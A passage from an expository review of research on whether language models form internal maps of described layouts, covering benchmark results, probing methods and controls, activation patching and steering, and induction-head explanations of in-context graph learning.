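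The random-walk network's training routes included many more ways of reaching each intersection. The network was also much larger and trained on about 30 times as many routes. Size alone doesn't explain its advantage, because an equally large network trained on slightly varied shortest routes did about as badly as the small one. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello, where a network trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 on compression and one trained on championship games scored 0.00.

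Even the random-walk network failed the compression test half the time. It scored 100% when the test covered only the next turn, so the failures appeared in longer continuations. The researchers also tried to reconstruct a street map from the network's routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added new ones only when a route required them. The resulting map included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers crossing other streets. When they instead added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

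*World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026) complicates this conclusion. It looked inside the random-walk network and found a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan. It argues that researchers should study separately how a network represents an environment, tracks its place in it and uses that information to choose a move. A network could have an accurate map and still give inconsistent directions if it lost track of its position.

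Other papers have used the same taxi test to compare training methods. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) compared four methods. Networks trained with each method scored 100% on legal next turns, and next-latent prediction had the best compression score, 0.71. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that training a network to predict several steps ahead also improved compression.

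#### A seating puzzle in words

Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models seating puzzles in words. Each puzzle has three people in three seats, and each statement gives a person's seat or the distance between two people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements allowed only one arrangement.

For the compression test, the researchers wrote two sets of statements that left the same arrangements possible. After each set, they asked the model whether each of five further statements could be true. A model failed if it accepted a statement after one set and rejected it after the other. GPT-4 passed only 21% of the time, although it could write out its reasoning. Qwen 1.5 110B had the best score, 53%.

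A single disagreement among the five further statements was enough to fail, so GPT-4 was more consistent than the 21% figure suggests. If the verdicts on each statement matched independently with the same probability p, then p⁵ = 0.21 and p is about 0.73. GPT-4 would then have contradicted itself on roughly a quarter of the statements.

The compression test was also harder than the puzzles GPT-4 solved perfectly, because its statements could leave several arrangements open and the model had to decide whether a new statement fitted any of them. GPT-4's contradictions show that it didn't reliably work out all the possible arrangements, but they are weaker evidence about how it handles a layout that the text fully determines.

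#### How does a model generalise from a few examples?

In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for the state differently, by giving trained networks a small amount of new data and studying how they generalised from it. In one experiment, a walker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five positions. They gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on a few labelled walks. A network that organises walks by position should give the same label to any two walks that end in the same place. Over many random labellings, it should also distinguish walks that end in different places.

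On both measures, a score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than an uninformative model's. With five positions, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running memory at each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. All the networks did well with two positions and worse as the line grew longer.

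The networks' first choice of next move was legal 100% of the time, but this proves little because staying put is always legal. A network that always ranked staying put first would also score 100%.

When the networks made errors, they tended to group positions that allowed the same next moves, such as the three middle positions on a five-position line, where the walker can go either way. In Othello, a network trained further to write out the board often got squares wrong, but the board it wrote frequently allowed the same moves as the real one, so it had recovered enough to find a legal move. A network could therefore do its original task well without organising its knowledge around the full layout. These results show that the missing information didn't guide how the network learned the new task, though the network may still have contained it.

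### Asking for the map itself

Researchers can also ask a model for its map. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2025) includes a "map sketching" task in SPACE, a benchmark based on tests from cognitive science. In the text version, the model reads a walk through an environment as a series of small character grids, each showing the area around the walker, with letters for landmarks. The model must then choose the correct map from four options, rather than draw one.

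| Text version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the map | 51.7% | 46.7% | 66.7% | 25% |
| Direction between landmarks | 29.2% | 28.7% | 66.7% | 25% |
| Distance between landmarks | 40.2% | 33.3% | 76.5% | 25% |

These 2024 models chose the right map about half the time but were barely better than chance at giving directions, even though a map of the landmarks would provide those directions. Choosing a map is probably easier because the wrong options distort the layout at random. A model may be able to reject an option by noticing a single misplaced landmark, so picking the right map doesn't require building one.

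The benchmark also includes a version of Tolman's shortcut test. The model reads a walk with unnecessary detours, then has to reach the goal by a shorter route. It gets full credit only if it takes the shortest path. GPT-4o scored 26.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20.0%. They did little better when they only had to retrace a route they had been shown (27.5% and 26.5%), so the low shortcut scores don't show a specific problem with finding new routes.

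#### Maps that models write out

In *Theory of Space*, a benchmark released in February, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked newer models to write a map from scratch. The layouts have three connected rooms with four objects in each. In the text version, the model turns, moves to objects and reads what is visible from each spot. The text gives directions and distances only in broad bands, such as "front-left" and "near", so the model has to combine several views to locate an object precisely.

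After each step, the model writes the coordinates of every object it has seen and the direction each one faces. MentalMap's scene graphs recorded mainly which object contained which, but these maps describe the geometry. The overall score is the average of three parts: the positions of the objects, the directions between pairs of objects, and the way each object faces. The position score is:

(K / N) × e^(−RMSE / L)

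Here N is the number of objects in the scene and K is the number on the model's map. RMSE is the typical error in their positions, and L is their typical distance from the starting point. If 12 objects typically lie five squares from the start and a model places all of them with a typical error of one square, it scores e^(−0.2), or about 0.82.

The models also answered nine kinds of question about the layout. In the active version, they first explored for themselves. In the passive version, they read a record of a program's thorough exploration, which is closer to reading a description.

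| Text version | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, passive | 90.4% | 86.5% |
| Questions, active | 72.0% | 81.5% |
| Written map, overall | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| Written map, positions | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| Written map, facing directions | 91.0% | 92.5% |

GPT-5.2 lost 18 points when it had to explore for itself, mainly because it often stopped too early. On passive questions about what someone would see from an object's position, GPT-5.2 scored 88% and Gemini 93%. Strong models can therefore handle changes of viewpoint well when the record contains enough information.

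Three people who explored five of the text layouts averaged 86.7% on the questions. They scored 66.6% when asked for coordinates, below GPT-5.2 (77.9%) and Gemini (81.0%). Writing exact coordinates from vague directions is hard without a way to draw, and people scored 100% on this task when they had tools such as a compass and protractor.

The models' maps were not very stable. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the estimated position of each object already seen had become less accurate since the previous step, and for both models it had in about a third of the checks. The models may have lost information they had worked out earlier. But the observations were vague, so a sensible new estimate could also be slightly worse than a lucky old one, and the models' outputs included some random variation.

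#### Updating the map

Zhang and colleagues then moved or turned four objects without telling the models which ones, and let them explore again. In the text version, both models scored 98–99% at identifying the changed objects. When they updated those objects' positions, they scored about 70%, slightly lower than for the positions on their original maps.

The researchers also checked whether the old layout still influenced the new map. For an object that had moved, they calculated:

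inertia = cos θ × e^(−d² / 2σ²)

θ is the angle between the direction of the remaining error and the direction of the old position, d is how far the model moved the object on its map, and σ is the usual size of the model's errors. Suppose a lamp moves four squares and σ is one square. Inertia is 0.61 if the model moves the lamp only one square on its map, and 0.01 if it moves the lamp three squares.

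Average inertia for positions was low in the text version, at 0.125 for GPT-5.2 and 0.057 for Gemini. GPT-5.2 kept an object's old facing direction 5.5% of the time and Gemini 7.9%, compared with 69% and 51% when they explored through images, so updating from text was much easier. But the models could still read their earlier observations in the text version, so they could have updated their maps by using the latest entry for each object, without changing any layout stored internally.

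#### Do the answers come from the written map?

When Zhang and colleagues gave the models the true map, the models' scores on the questions rose to about 95%. The map format therefore contains nearly everything the questions require, and the models can use it. But when the models had to write their own map before answering, their scores fell slightly.

The researchers conclude that the models' internal picture is better than the map they write down, and that the models lose some detail when writing it. The drop also fits another explanation, that the models have no complete internal map and normally work out each answer from the observations. Making them write a map first would then add errors they could otherwise avoid.

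Given the same observations, models tended to answer better in scenes where their maps were more accurate. In the text version, the correlation was 0.42 for GPT-5.2 and 0.47 for Gemini, so differences in map accuracy account for about 18% to 22% of the variation in question scores. This correlation doesn't show that the models answered from their maps, because a scene that was hard to explore could lower both scores. Comparing individual mistakes would be a better test. If a model answers from a map that puts a lamp two squares too far east, its answers about the lamp should contain the same error.

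## Can a described layout be read from a model's hidden states, and does editing it change the answer?

A model's answers alone can't show whether it has a map, but with open models, researchers can also record and change the hidden states. They can look for the described layout in those states, then change an object's position in them and see whether the model's answers change to match.

### How a probe works

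To build a linear probe, x̂ = w · h + b, for left-to-right position in walks like the apple walk, a researcher would:

1. Write a few thousand walks with different objects and shapes, and work out each object's true coordinates.
2. Run the model on each walk and record the hidden state at every object's name in one layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.
3. Find the weights w and the constant b that make the total squared error, Σ(x − w · h − b)², as small as possible. This is least squares, the usual way to draw a straight line through a cloud of points, but with 4,096 weights in place of a single slope.
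4. Keep the weights fixed and predict the coordinates in walks that played no part in the fitting.
5. Calculate R² from those predictions, then repeat the process for the other layers and for the up-and-down coordinate.

Suppose the true left-to-right positions of the apple, banana, orange and grape are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the probe predicts 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8. The squared errors add up to 0.18. Guessing the average, 0.5, every time would give a total of 1, so R² is 1 − 0.18/1 = 0.82.

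On new walks, R² can also fall below zero, meaning the probe did worse than guessing the average. This often happens when there are more weights than examples, because least squares can then fit the data perfectly, noise included, and predict new walks poorly. Many researchers add a penalty for large weights to limit the problem.

### What else could a probe be reading?

A probe that does well on new walks has found something that varies with position, but it may not be position itself. Each of the likely alternatives needs its own control:

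| What the probe might be using | How to check |
|---|---|
| Memorised layouts or object names | Test on new layouts, and on objects that never appeared in the fitting |
| Order in the text, since objects named later in a walk tend to be further from the start | Shuffle the coordinates among objects named at the same step, and fit again |
| Words such as "left" or "row 2" | Test positions that the text never states, and fit the same kind of probe to the words alone |
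| Chance patterns in long lists of numbers | Shuffle all the coordinates, or use an untrained copy of the model |

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe has memorised words. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising which label goes with each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. If a probe scored 0.90 on real positions and 0.85 on random ones, its selectivity would be only 0.05, and memorisation could explain most of its accuracy.

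Controlling for order in the text requires a narrower kind of shuffling. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels only among hidden states at the same position in the text. A probe that relied on position alone would do equally well on the shuffled labels.

Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026), in *Autoregressive Mosaics*, asked text-only models to write programs that draw pictures, then tried to predict from the hidden states which parts of the canvas each model would fill. For GLM-4 32B, a probe fitted to the hidden states from before the model had written any code reached an R² of 0.32. In the words-only check, a probe given only the words of the prompt reached 0.12, so more than a third of the first probe's score could be reached without the hidden states.

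### Positions that the model has to work out

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, tested positions that the text doesn't state. They wrote three kinds of multiple-choice puzzle in English, Chinese and Arabic:

- **Relations.** D is behind C, B is left of A, C is behind B, and E is right of D. Where is E relative to A? The step left and the step right cancel out, so E is directly behind A.
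- **Orientation.** You face north, then turn right, left, around and right. You end up facing west.
- **Final position.** You start at (0, 0, 0) and follow a list of moves, reflections, rotations and changes of scale in three dimensions.

The relation puzzles had 3 to 10 links and the other two kinds had 2 to 10 steps. For each kind of puzzle in each language, An and colleagues fitted probes on 2,000 puzzles and tested them on 200 new ones. These are the English results for the versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B that their developers had trained to follow instructions, using the best layer for each probe:

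| | Qwen: right answers | Qwen: R² | Llama: right answers | Llama: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 49% | 0.37 | 4% | 0.38 |
| Orientation | 28% | −0.01 | 2% | −0.01 |
| Final position | 62% | 0.40 | 2% | 0.39 |

Random guessing would get 25% of the answers right. In Chinese and Arabic, R² was lower for relations (0.24 to 0.27), 0.35 to 0.46 for final position, and again about zero for orientation.

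The R² values here come from the paper's results table, which disagrees with its text. For Qwen's final position, the text gives about 0.25 near layer 16, and the table gives 0.40 at layer 20. The table also has problems. Llama's Chinese and Arabic entries for final position are identical to the last digit, and the best layer listed for the untuned Qwen2.5-7B is 31, but that model has only 28 layers. The paper's finding that instruction-tuned models have stronger spatial representations depends on the untuned Qwen row, so the evidence for it is weak.

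An R² of 0.38 means that the probe's typical error is √(1 − 0.38), or about 0.79, times the error from always guessing the average, which is only about a fifth smaller. For final position, the probe's predictions were off by about 1.8 units on average. These probes did not find anything like an exact map, though the models may store positions more precisely in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

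The model may achieve even this modest success without working out any positions. In the relation puzzle above, the facts contain "left" once, "right" once and "behind" twice. Adding up those words gives the right answer without following the chain from A to E. This shortcut can fail when some facts are irrelevant to the question, but it would often come close. It also works on a list of moves, at least until a reflection or rotation changes what the earlier moves contributed.

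Word counts would not help a linear probe recover orientation. Four right turns return you to your original heading, so heading cycles as turns add up, and a weighted sum of word counts can't reproduce a cycle. A probe that used only word counts would therefore do moderately well on relations and final position but fail on orientation, which is the pattern An and colleagues found. Fitting a probe to the word counts alone would show how much of the 0.4 they explain.

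#### Did Llama know more than its answers showed?

Llama's R² was about as high as Qwen's, but Llama got almost every question wrong. This may mean that Llama had the spatial information but didn't use it.

Llama's scores are too low to be explained by a failure to use information in its hidden states. A model that lacked useful information, or couldn't use it, should still get about 25% right by guessing, but Llama scored between 0% and 4% in all nine combinations of puzzle and language. It did just as badly on orientation, where the probe found no information for it to use.

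Failure to answer in the required format better explains Llama's low scores. The prompt ended with "The answer is", and the model had only one token to give a letter. If Llama began to write "behind" instead of "C", it would have scored zero however well it understood the layout. An and colleagues describe picking the most likely of the four letters, which should have prevented this, so the scoring program may not have worked as described. Comparing the probabilities Llama gave to A, B, C and D would show whether the format was the problem. Until someone does that, the low scores can't show whether Llama had knowledge it didn't use.

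### The place or the word?

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) used much simpler descriptions, such as "the watch is to the right of the radio". The researchers fitted linear probes to Llama-3.2-3B's hidden states on 10,000 such sentences to detect whether one object was above, below, left or right of another. The probes were very accurate in all but the earliest layers.

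The sentence already contains the word "right", so attention can carry that word into later hidden states, where a probe can read it even if the model hasn't placed either object anywhere. A better test is to probe for the radio's position. The radio is to the left of the watch, but the word "left" never appears, so a probe that reads positions should output "left". Another option is to ask about two objects that no single sentence connects.

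If such directions represent places, they should add up as coordinates do. If left is (−1, 0) and above is (0, 1), then "above and to the left" should be their sum, (−1, 1). Researchers can compare the model's direction for "above and to the left" with that sum using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The result can mislead if they first project the vectors into a few dimensions, as people often do to plot them, because the projection discards the other dimensions.

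Suppose the cosine between the combined relation and the sum is 1 in a three-dimensional projection but 0.4 in the model's full space. The sum then accounts for only 16% (0.4 squared) of the combined direction's squared length, and the other 84% is perpendicular to the sum. The projection would show a tidy set of axes even though it left out most of the combined direction.

A cosine of 0.4 would still be well above chance, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. But the words alone could produce it, since a sentence that says "above and to the left" contains both "above" and "left", and its hidden states may contain some information about each word.

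Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, ran a test that is harder to pass using the wording alone. They described objects on a grid with sentences such as "The ball is left of the plane" and "The ball is below the shirt". They shuffled the sentences and randomly switched between equivalent wordings, such as "the plane is right of the ball". They then listed the objects in a fixed order after the description and gave the probe the hidden states from that list. Objects that were neighbours on the grid were therefore no closer together in the list than other objects.

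Their probe maps the hidden states into a smaller space, where the distance between two objects should show how many links separate them and the direction should show how they are related. They fitted it on 30 layouts, each described in 20 ways, and tested it on 50 new layouts. They scored it by rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe puts all the pairs in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one.

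A probe on the middle layers of Llama 3 8B scored about 0.8 for distance and 0.5 to 0.7 for the type of relation across grids, family trees, metro maps and two other kinds of structure. On an untrained copy of the model, it scored about zero. Scores were higher for larger models and fell as the number of objects grew. New phrases such as "rightward of" lowered the scores slightly, while new object names lowered them much more, though still not to chance, so the probe had partly learned the particular names.

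The distance score is more interesting than the relation score because it includes pairs that no sentence mentions together, whereas the relation score covers only neighbours, whose relation the text states. But the distance score is better evidence of topology than of coordinates. If the model merely added a trace of each neighbour to an object's hidden state, connected objects would be closer together in the probe's space even if the model had not calculated where anything was.

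### One grid in six formats

If a model turned every description of a layout into the same map, a probe fitted to one format should also work on others. Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, tested this with a 5 by 5 grid that held an agent and a goal. At each step, the model read their positions and chose to move up, down, left or right. The text gave the positions in one of six formats: JSON coordinates, chess squares, a grid of symbols, a grid of words, or prose that described the grid row by row or column by column.

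The format made a large difference to the smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B reached the goal in 66% of games with JSON but in at most 30% with each of the four formats without coordinates. The 90-billion-parameter model succeeded in 98% of games with JSON, and the two largest models stayed above 74% in every format.

Martorell then averaged the 8B model's hidden states over each prompt and trained probes to predict which squares the agent and the goal were on. The probes beat versions fitted to shuffled positions in every layer and every format, but they could have done so while predicting very little, because the shuffled versions had an R² far below zero on new data. Each format had 50 games of 3 to 10 moves, so each probe had at most 500 examples for its 4,096 weights, and all the probes fit their training data perfectly, with an R² of 1.

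When Martorell fitted a probe to one format and tested it on another, R² dropped sharply, though less between similar formats such as JSON and chess squares. Even in the final layer, where transfer was better than average, only probes tested on their own format did significantly better than the shuffled versions. Most of the information these probes used was therefore specific to the format. A shared map could still exist alongside that information, since fitting a probe to one format doesn't favor the part that all six have in common.

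To look for that part, Martorell examined the individual numbers, or units, in the hidden states. Each layer has 4,096 units, or 131,072 across the model. No unit worked like a place cell in a rat's brain, which tracks a particular location, because none tracked the same square of the grid in all six formats. But 448 units tracked the agent's left-to-right position in every format, and 258 tracked its up-and-down position. Both counts were well above those in a shuffled control.

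Martorell warns that many of the units that track position within a single format probably just reflect the input text, because similar prompts produce similar hidden states. In some layers, more than half the units correlated with a spatial feature in at least one format. Requiring a unit to pass in all six formats removes much of this problem, but two sources of error remain:

- The prompt included the model's earlier moves, written the same way in every format. An agent that has gone right several times is more likely to be on the right side of the grid, so a unit that tracked the word "RIGHT" could seem to track position.
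- Martorell recorded the units just as the model chose its next move. An agent on the left edge will usually need to go right, so a unit linked to the coming move would also correlate with position.

Comparing positions while holding the past and coming moves constant would rule out both.

Another group of 286 units predicted, in all six formats, whether the chosen move would bring the agent closer to the goal. These units were also more active on everyday questions about space, such as where to find a stapler in an office, than on other questions. The position units showed no such difference, so this test gave no evidence that they belong to a general system for representing space.

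### What happens when researchers edit the hidden states?

Martorell set the position units to zero and had the model play again with the JSON format. It reached the goal in 62% of 50 games, compared with 59% of 100 games for the intact model. Setting the 286 units that predicted good moves to zero gave 55%. These differences are too small to mean much, since they are smaller than the gap between the intact model's 59% here and its 66% in the earlier experiment.

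A representation is inert if a probe can decode it but it plays no part in the model's answer to the task. The position units may be inert, but this experiment can't establish that because other units may carry the same information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) similarly argues that removing a single direction does not test whether a network needs the information. Fitting a new probe after the removal can check whether the information is still there.

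Nearly 60% of all the units correlated with good moves in the JSON format. When Martorell silenced all the correlated units, the model stopped producing coherent output, so we can't conclude anything about navigation in particular from this result.

#### Removing features and copying states

An and colleagues tried to remove spatial information more selectively from Qwen2.5-7B. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary had 114,688 features, with about 220 to 300 active at a time. Between 3% and 5% of the features responded to something spatial, such as a compass direction or a range of coordinates.

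Removing the most important spatial features lowered accuracy on final position by 14.5%, while removing non-spatial features had almost no effect. This suggests that the model was using at least some of the spatial features. An and colleagues report a larger drop of 29% for orientation, which is hard to accept as evidence because Qwen scored 23% to 28% on those puzzles, about the same as guessing, and the probes found no orientation in its hidden states. The model had no orientation skill to remove, so the drop could instead mean that the edit interfered with how it picked an answer letter.

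The important features for the three kinds of puzzle overlapped by only 12% to 18%. An and colleagues conclude that the model's spatial representations are fragmented, unlike a cognitive map that serves many purposes. But they seem to have trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of puzzle, and two autoencoders can split the same information into different features. A fairer test would train one autoencoder on all the puzzles, or check whether a position probe fitted to one kind works on another.

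They also used patching, in which they changed one instruction in a final-position puzzle, such as "move left" to "move right", and copied hidden states from the changed version into the original. In layers 14 to 18, this moved the model's answers towards the position given by the changed instruction. The model was clearly using something in those hidden states. But patching copies everything that differs between the two texts, including the word "right", so the model might still have calculated the position afterwards from the new instruction.

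In the last layers, patching had little effect and the probes' R² fell. An and colleagues take this as a sign that spatial information fades before the model can use it. By that stage, though, the model has to output a letter from A to D, and it no longer needs the coordinates once that letter is determined.

#### Moving an object

Steering is more precise than patching because it adds only the direction being tested. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* also edited hidden states along the directions its probes had learned. Because the sentences stated the relation, even a successful edit would not show that the model had moved an object. Adding the direction for "left" might have the same effect as swapping one word for another.

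Diego-Simón and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B while it answered questions about which object stood in a given relation to another. Adding a relation's direction to the hidden state of the correct object made the right answer more likely, and subtracting it made that answer less likely, mainly in the middle layers. A closer test of a map would be to move the correct object away and see whether the model named whichever object was now in the right place.

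In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) provide the clearest evidence that editing a location changes the answer. They gave models short descriptions of two or three coloured shapes and asked, for example, whether the blue square was to the left or right of the green triangle. Some of the models could also process images, but Mistral 7B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral Nemo were text-only.

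They first computed an average hidden state for each location. For "left", for example, they took the hidden state of each object on the left, subtracted that object's average across all locations, and averaged the results. This removed what was particular to an object, such as a blue square, and kept what the objects on the left had in common.

Then they edited the hidden states where the question named the two objects, leaving the description and question unchanged. If the square was on the left and the triangle on the right, they added the difference "right" minus "left" to the square's hidden state and subtracted it from the triangle's. At the most effective layer, the model's preferred answer switched to match the new locations in 47% of cases for Mistral 7B, 65% for Qwen3-8B and 46% for Mistral Nemo.

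Editing a hidden state can change an answer just by disrupting the model, so Song and colleagues also tried random directions of the same length, directions from shuffled locations, and directions at right angles to the real one. All of these switched far fewer answers. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) likewise found that, in ten models that process images, pushing an object along the wrong axis or adding the right direction at an unrelated word had almost no effect.

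In early layers, patching hidden states affected the answer most at the objects' names in the description. In middle layers, the effect was largest at their names in the question, and in late layers, at the final token. The model seems to carry each object's location from the description to the question and compare the locations there. Patching the description also changed the location information at the question, as this account predicts.

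"Is the square left of the triangle?" and "Is the triangle left of the square?" have opposite answers for the same layout, so the model has to distinguish the object being located from the reference point. Song and colleagues found a separate direction in the hidden states that marks this distinction. Disrupting it made the right answer less likely. This is closer to a map than a stored answer would be, because the same location information can be used to answer both questions.

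The models were not always reliable at this. On descriptions of real photographs, Mistral Nemo answered 74.5% of questions correctly but got both versions of a question right only 50% of the time. If its mistakes on the two versions were independent, it would have got both right about 56% of the time. Strengthening the direction that marks the two roles raised the 50% to 58.8%, so at least some of the mistakes came from confusing the roles rather than misplacing the objects.

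These scenes have only two or three objects, and the description states how they are arranged, so the model has little to work out. A harder test would describe a walk past ten objects, then edit the hidden states to move one of them. If the model has a map, its answers about that object's direction, distance and nearest neighbours should all change to fit the new location, and its answers about the other nine should stay the same.

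## Why do a model's activations come to resemble the graph it is reading about?

A description of a walk can list the places the walker passes without mentioning directions. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B lists like this and found that its hidden states gradually came to mirror the layout behind the walk. In-context learning means picking up a pattern from the text at hand, without further training. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the model predicts the next place from this internal layout, or whether the layout is a side effect of a simpler prediction method.

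### Words on a grid

Park and colleagues placed 16 common words at random on a 4 by 4 grid and took a random walk, writing down the word at each place:

apple bird milk sand sun plane opera …

The model had to predict the next word, which could be any neighbour of the current place. The text never mentions a grid. A reader could work out at most the grid's topology, because rotating or flipping the grid would not change the possible walks.

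The researchers also tested a ring of 10 places and a hexagonal grid of 30. For the ring, the text consisted of randomly chosen pairs of neighbours instead of a walk.

To get one vector for each place, they took the model's hidden states for the last 50 words and averaged those that belonged to the same word. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions, called components, along which the vectors vary most. Plotting the vectors along the first two components gives the two-dimensional picture that preserves the most variation.

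The picture of the activations showed no layout until the model had read enough text, when it came to look like a grid with neighbouring words next to each other but the outer places squeezed together. On the ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as one might expect for two fruits. By layer 26 they were almost opposite each other, matching their positions on the ring. Smaller Llama and Gemma models gave similar pictures. Park and colleagues compare their results to studies in which people watched random walks over pictures, and brain scans then showed a graph-like structure in the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex.

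Because flat pictures can mislead, the researchers also measured the resemblance with Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average hidden state for place i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if places i and j are connected and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when connected places have similar hidden states. It would also be zero if every place had the same hidden state. To rule that out, Park and colleagues repeated the measurement after rescaling the states and got similar but noisier results.

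They measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to all valid next words. If the walker is at "bird", whose only neighbours are "apple" and "milk", and the model gives these words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, its accuracy is 0.8.

The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise steeply. Park and colleagues concluded that the model learns the structure first and that this reorganisation lets it predict well. They suggested that the model in effect searches for a low-energy arrangement. They also proved that the first two components of such an arrangement would match the graph's spectral embedding, a standard way of drawing a graph from its connections. The cosine similarity between the model's components and this embedding was about 0.95 for the grid, 0.94 for the ring and 0.75 for the hexagonal grid.

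The timing is weak evidence that the arrangement causes the accuracy. A single process could produce both, with the arrangement appearing a little earlier.

### Could the model just remember what came next?

Park and colleagues considered a simpler explanation, that the model remembers which words followed which. To predict how accuracy would rise under this explanation, they assumed that a model would score 1 at any place it had already seen and 0 at any other. If each word in the text is a random pick from n places, the chance that a given place has appeared among l words is:

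p = 1 − ((n − 1) / n)ˡ

With 50 places, p is 0.64 after 50 words and 0.87 after 100. A second version required two sightings, which gives 0.26 and 0.60.

Neither curve fitted Llama's results on a 50-place ring or a 25-place grid, where accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster. The turning point came later on larger grids, following a power law. Park and colleagues compared this to percolation, in which links added at random suddenly join many small clusters into one large one, though they call the analogy loose.

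The mismatch rules out a model that copies perfectly after one or two sightings, but not one that copies weakly at first and more reliably as examples accumulate. On a 16-place grid, the first formula gives an accuracy above 0.99 after 100 words, while Llama needed about 1,000 words to reach 0.90. Llama therefore did worse than a perfect copier, so its accuracy alone doesn't require an explanation beyond copying. Its accuracy was also generally below both curves on larger hexagonal grids.

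In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the grid task with other models. Instead of using the formula, they directly counted how often the current word had already appeared with a successor. They treat such curves as showing when copying becomes possible, and caution against reading them as upper limits on what a model can learn about the graph.

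### Weekdays in the wrong order

Llama's hidden states already arrange the days of the week in a circle. Park and colleagues placed the days around a ring in a shuffled order and gave the model pairs of days that were next to each other on it.

The first two principal components still showed the ordinary week. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth, the only components in which the energy fell as the text grew longer. But the model's predictions followed the ordinary week only briefly, and with enough pairs the model predicted neighbours on the new ring.

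So a layout learned from a prompt can exist alongside a stronger one from training without replacing it. The first two components can also be a poor guide to behaviour, since in this experiment they contained a ring that no longer matched what the model did. The experiment doesn't show whether the model used the new ring in components three and four or just remembered the new pairs.

### Induction circuits

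Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argued that remembering pairs is enough. The mechanism Arditi proposed is one that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, had described four years earlier. Attention works through many separate units called heads, each of which picks out certain earlier tokens and copies information from them. Two kinds of head can together apply the rule "if B followed A before, predict B after A":

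1. A previous-token head copies information about each word into the hidden state of the word after it. After "apple bird", the state at "bird" contains a trace of "apple".
2. When "apple" comes up again, an induction head looks for earlier words that carry a trace of "apple". It finds "bird" and raises the probability of "bird" as the next word.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a circuit called a "statistical induction head", which gives each possible next word a probability based on how often it has followed the current one. If both "house" and another word have followed "apple", the circuit can divide the probability between them.

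Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours on the grid, so every successor the circuit retrieves is a valid answer. The circuit needs no information about the rest of the grid.

Arditi tested this by ablation. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. To find the relevant ones, Arditi gave the model random strings of 32 tokens repeated once, and ranked the heads by how closely their attention followed each of the two patterns. Then Arditi set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero and ran the grid task again with 1,400 words:

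| Heads removed | Accuracy, approximately | Does the PCA picture still look like a grid? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Yes |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 | Yes |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | No |

The model's accuracy depended heavily on a few attention heads. Removing the top four induction heads lowered accuracy to about 0.60, and removing only the top two previous-token heads lowered it below 0.60. Accuracy still rose as the text grew longer when the induction heads were removed, but it levelled off when the previous-token heads were removed.

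The third row is the strongest evidence against Park and colleagues' explanation. The grid was still visible, yet accuracy had fallen by more than half, so having the grid in its hidden states is not enough for the model to predict well. The model may still need the grid, though, since the only ablation that destroyed it also had the largest effect on accuracy.

Arditi writes in the conference abstract that induction circuits can "fully" explain the model's performance, which is more than these numbers show. Spreading the probability evenly over all 16 words would give a score of about 0.19, and the model still scored twice that without its top 32 induction heads. Weaker induction heads may account for the remaining performance, but so might another mechanism.

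### How copying can draw a grid

Arditi also proposed an explanation for the picture. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to the current word's hidden state. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many visits, the hidden state for each word therefore contains the word itself plus a blend of its neighbours:

ẽᵢ = eᵢ + the average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of place i

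where eᵢ is the original vector for place i and ẽᵢ is the mixed one.

A path of four places, A–B–C–D, shows what this does. Start with vectors that contain no information about the path:

| Place | Before mixing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0) |
| C | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5) |
| D | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

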